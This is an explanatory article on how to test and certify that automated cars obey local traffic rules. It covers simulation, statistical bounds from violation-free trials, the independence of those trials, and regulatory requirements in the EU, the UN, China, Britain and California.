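Simulated drivers are only as good as the recordings or rules behind them, and testing a planner that uses cameras also requires realistic images. Cao and colleagues can render real streets from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the recorded one. Similar methods could perhaps replace a sign or a number plate without changing the rest of the street. The tester would have to check that the planner reacts to the new sign rather than to flaws in the edited image, for example by replacing some signs with identical copies.

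On a test track, engineers can change only the signs at a junction and test how a car responds with its real cameras and brakes. But a track has few other road users, and the other drivers know they are in a test.

Testers cannot replay the same traffic on a public road under a different law, and when they compare jurisdictions, lane widths, signals and driving habits differ along with the rules. The border between New York City and neighbouring Nassau County comes fairly close to a matched test, because state law is largely the same on both sides and the cars carry the same plates, but the default rule for turning on red differs. Testers would still need many junctions on each side to average out the differences between streets.

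### How many clean trials are enough?

If a planner breaks a rule with probability p at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 red lights without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

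| Opportunities without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a planner commits one violation in n opportunities, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 opportunities. To show that a planner turns illegally less often than drivers who do so 2% of the time, a tester needs about 150 opportunities without a violation.

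Opportunities to test a model are hard to find. The rule on turning at a red light can be tested only when the car is first in line, its route turns towards the kerb and the way is clear. If one red light in 20 meets these conditions, finding 300 opportunities takes 6,000 red lights.

The test visits also have to be independent. Suppose a car makes 30 visits to each of ten junctions and always behaves the same way at a given junction. The 300 visits then provide only as much information as ten, so the upper bound is 26%. If a planner always makes the same choices in the same simulated scene, running it there 300 times provides even less information, because every run after the first repeats the result.

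Distance driven is a poor substitute for counting the opportunities to break a rule. A million miles in San Francisco include no junction where German priority to the right applies. With n at zero, the chance of seeing no violations, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for every p, so the miles can't rule out any violation rate, even 100%. The same is true of the rules for passing a stopped tram if the test city has no trams. Such miles may still test skills the car needs everywhere, such as braking and detecting other vehicles, but they can't show whether it follows these local rules.

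A company that wants to prove that its model obeys local rules should publish, for each rule and jurisdiction, how many times the rule applied and how many times the model broke it. A single violation rate per mile would mostly reflect the rules that apply most often, such as speed limits.

### What regulators require

Regulators require automated cars to obey local traffic law, but they mostly let manufacturers choose how to show that the cars do. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Recital 7 leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles circulate in traffic, so a car with EU approval must still follow each country's own rules.

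UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits other regulatory systems. The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the official notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

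The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require the system to comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to prove this in a safety case, a structured file of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. The rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed GTR, lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as required evidence, along with monitoring after the cars enter service.

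This flexibility makes sense for software that changes often, but the quality of the evidence will depend heavily on the assessor. A developer could cite millions of miles in a safety case without stating how many of them tested compliance with a particular local rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a guidance document on evidence, then still in draft, that may give more detailed advice.

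The UN Regulation also belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals. This works well for brakes, which do the same job everywhere. But tests on German roads don't show whether a model makes hook turns correctly in Melbourne, so a country that accepts a foreign approval would still need test results for its own rules.

China has proposed a much more specific method, which GlobalAutoRegs (2025) summarises. It would hold automated cars to the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, and tests them in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. If each criterion needed 300 separate clean opportunities, the total would be 119,400. Testing several criteria in one scene would reduce this number, but most of the trials would still have to take place in simulation.

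Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets separate requirements for safety and legality. A self-driving car must be able to travel "legally", which the Act defines as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles that aims for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The separate legal requirement is useful because careful drivers sometimes break minor rules, so matching them would not prove that a car obeys the law. The Act sets no numerical limit for "acceptably low", but the limit strongly affects how much testing is needed, since showing a rate below 0.1% takes ten times as many trials without an infraction as showing one below 1%.

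The US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requested public comments on the UN proposal in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but states make most US traffic law. California requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify that it designed them to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local regulations, except where breaking a rule makes people safer. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could become the first public record of such violations, but they will give a violation rate only if companies also report how many opportunities their cars had to break each rule.
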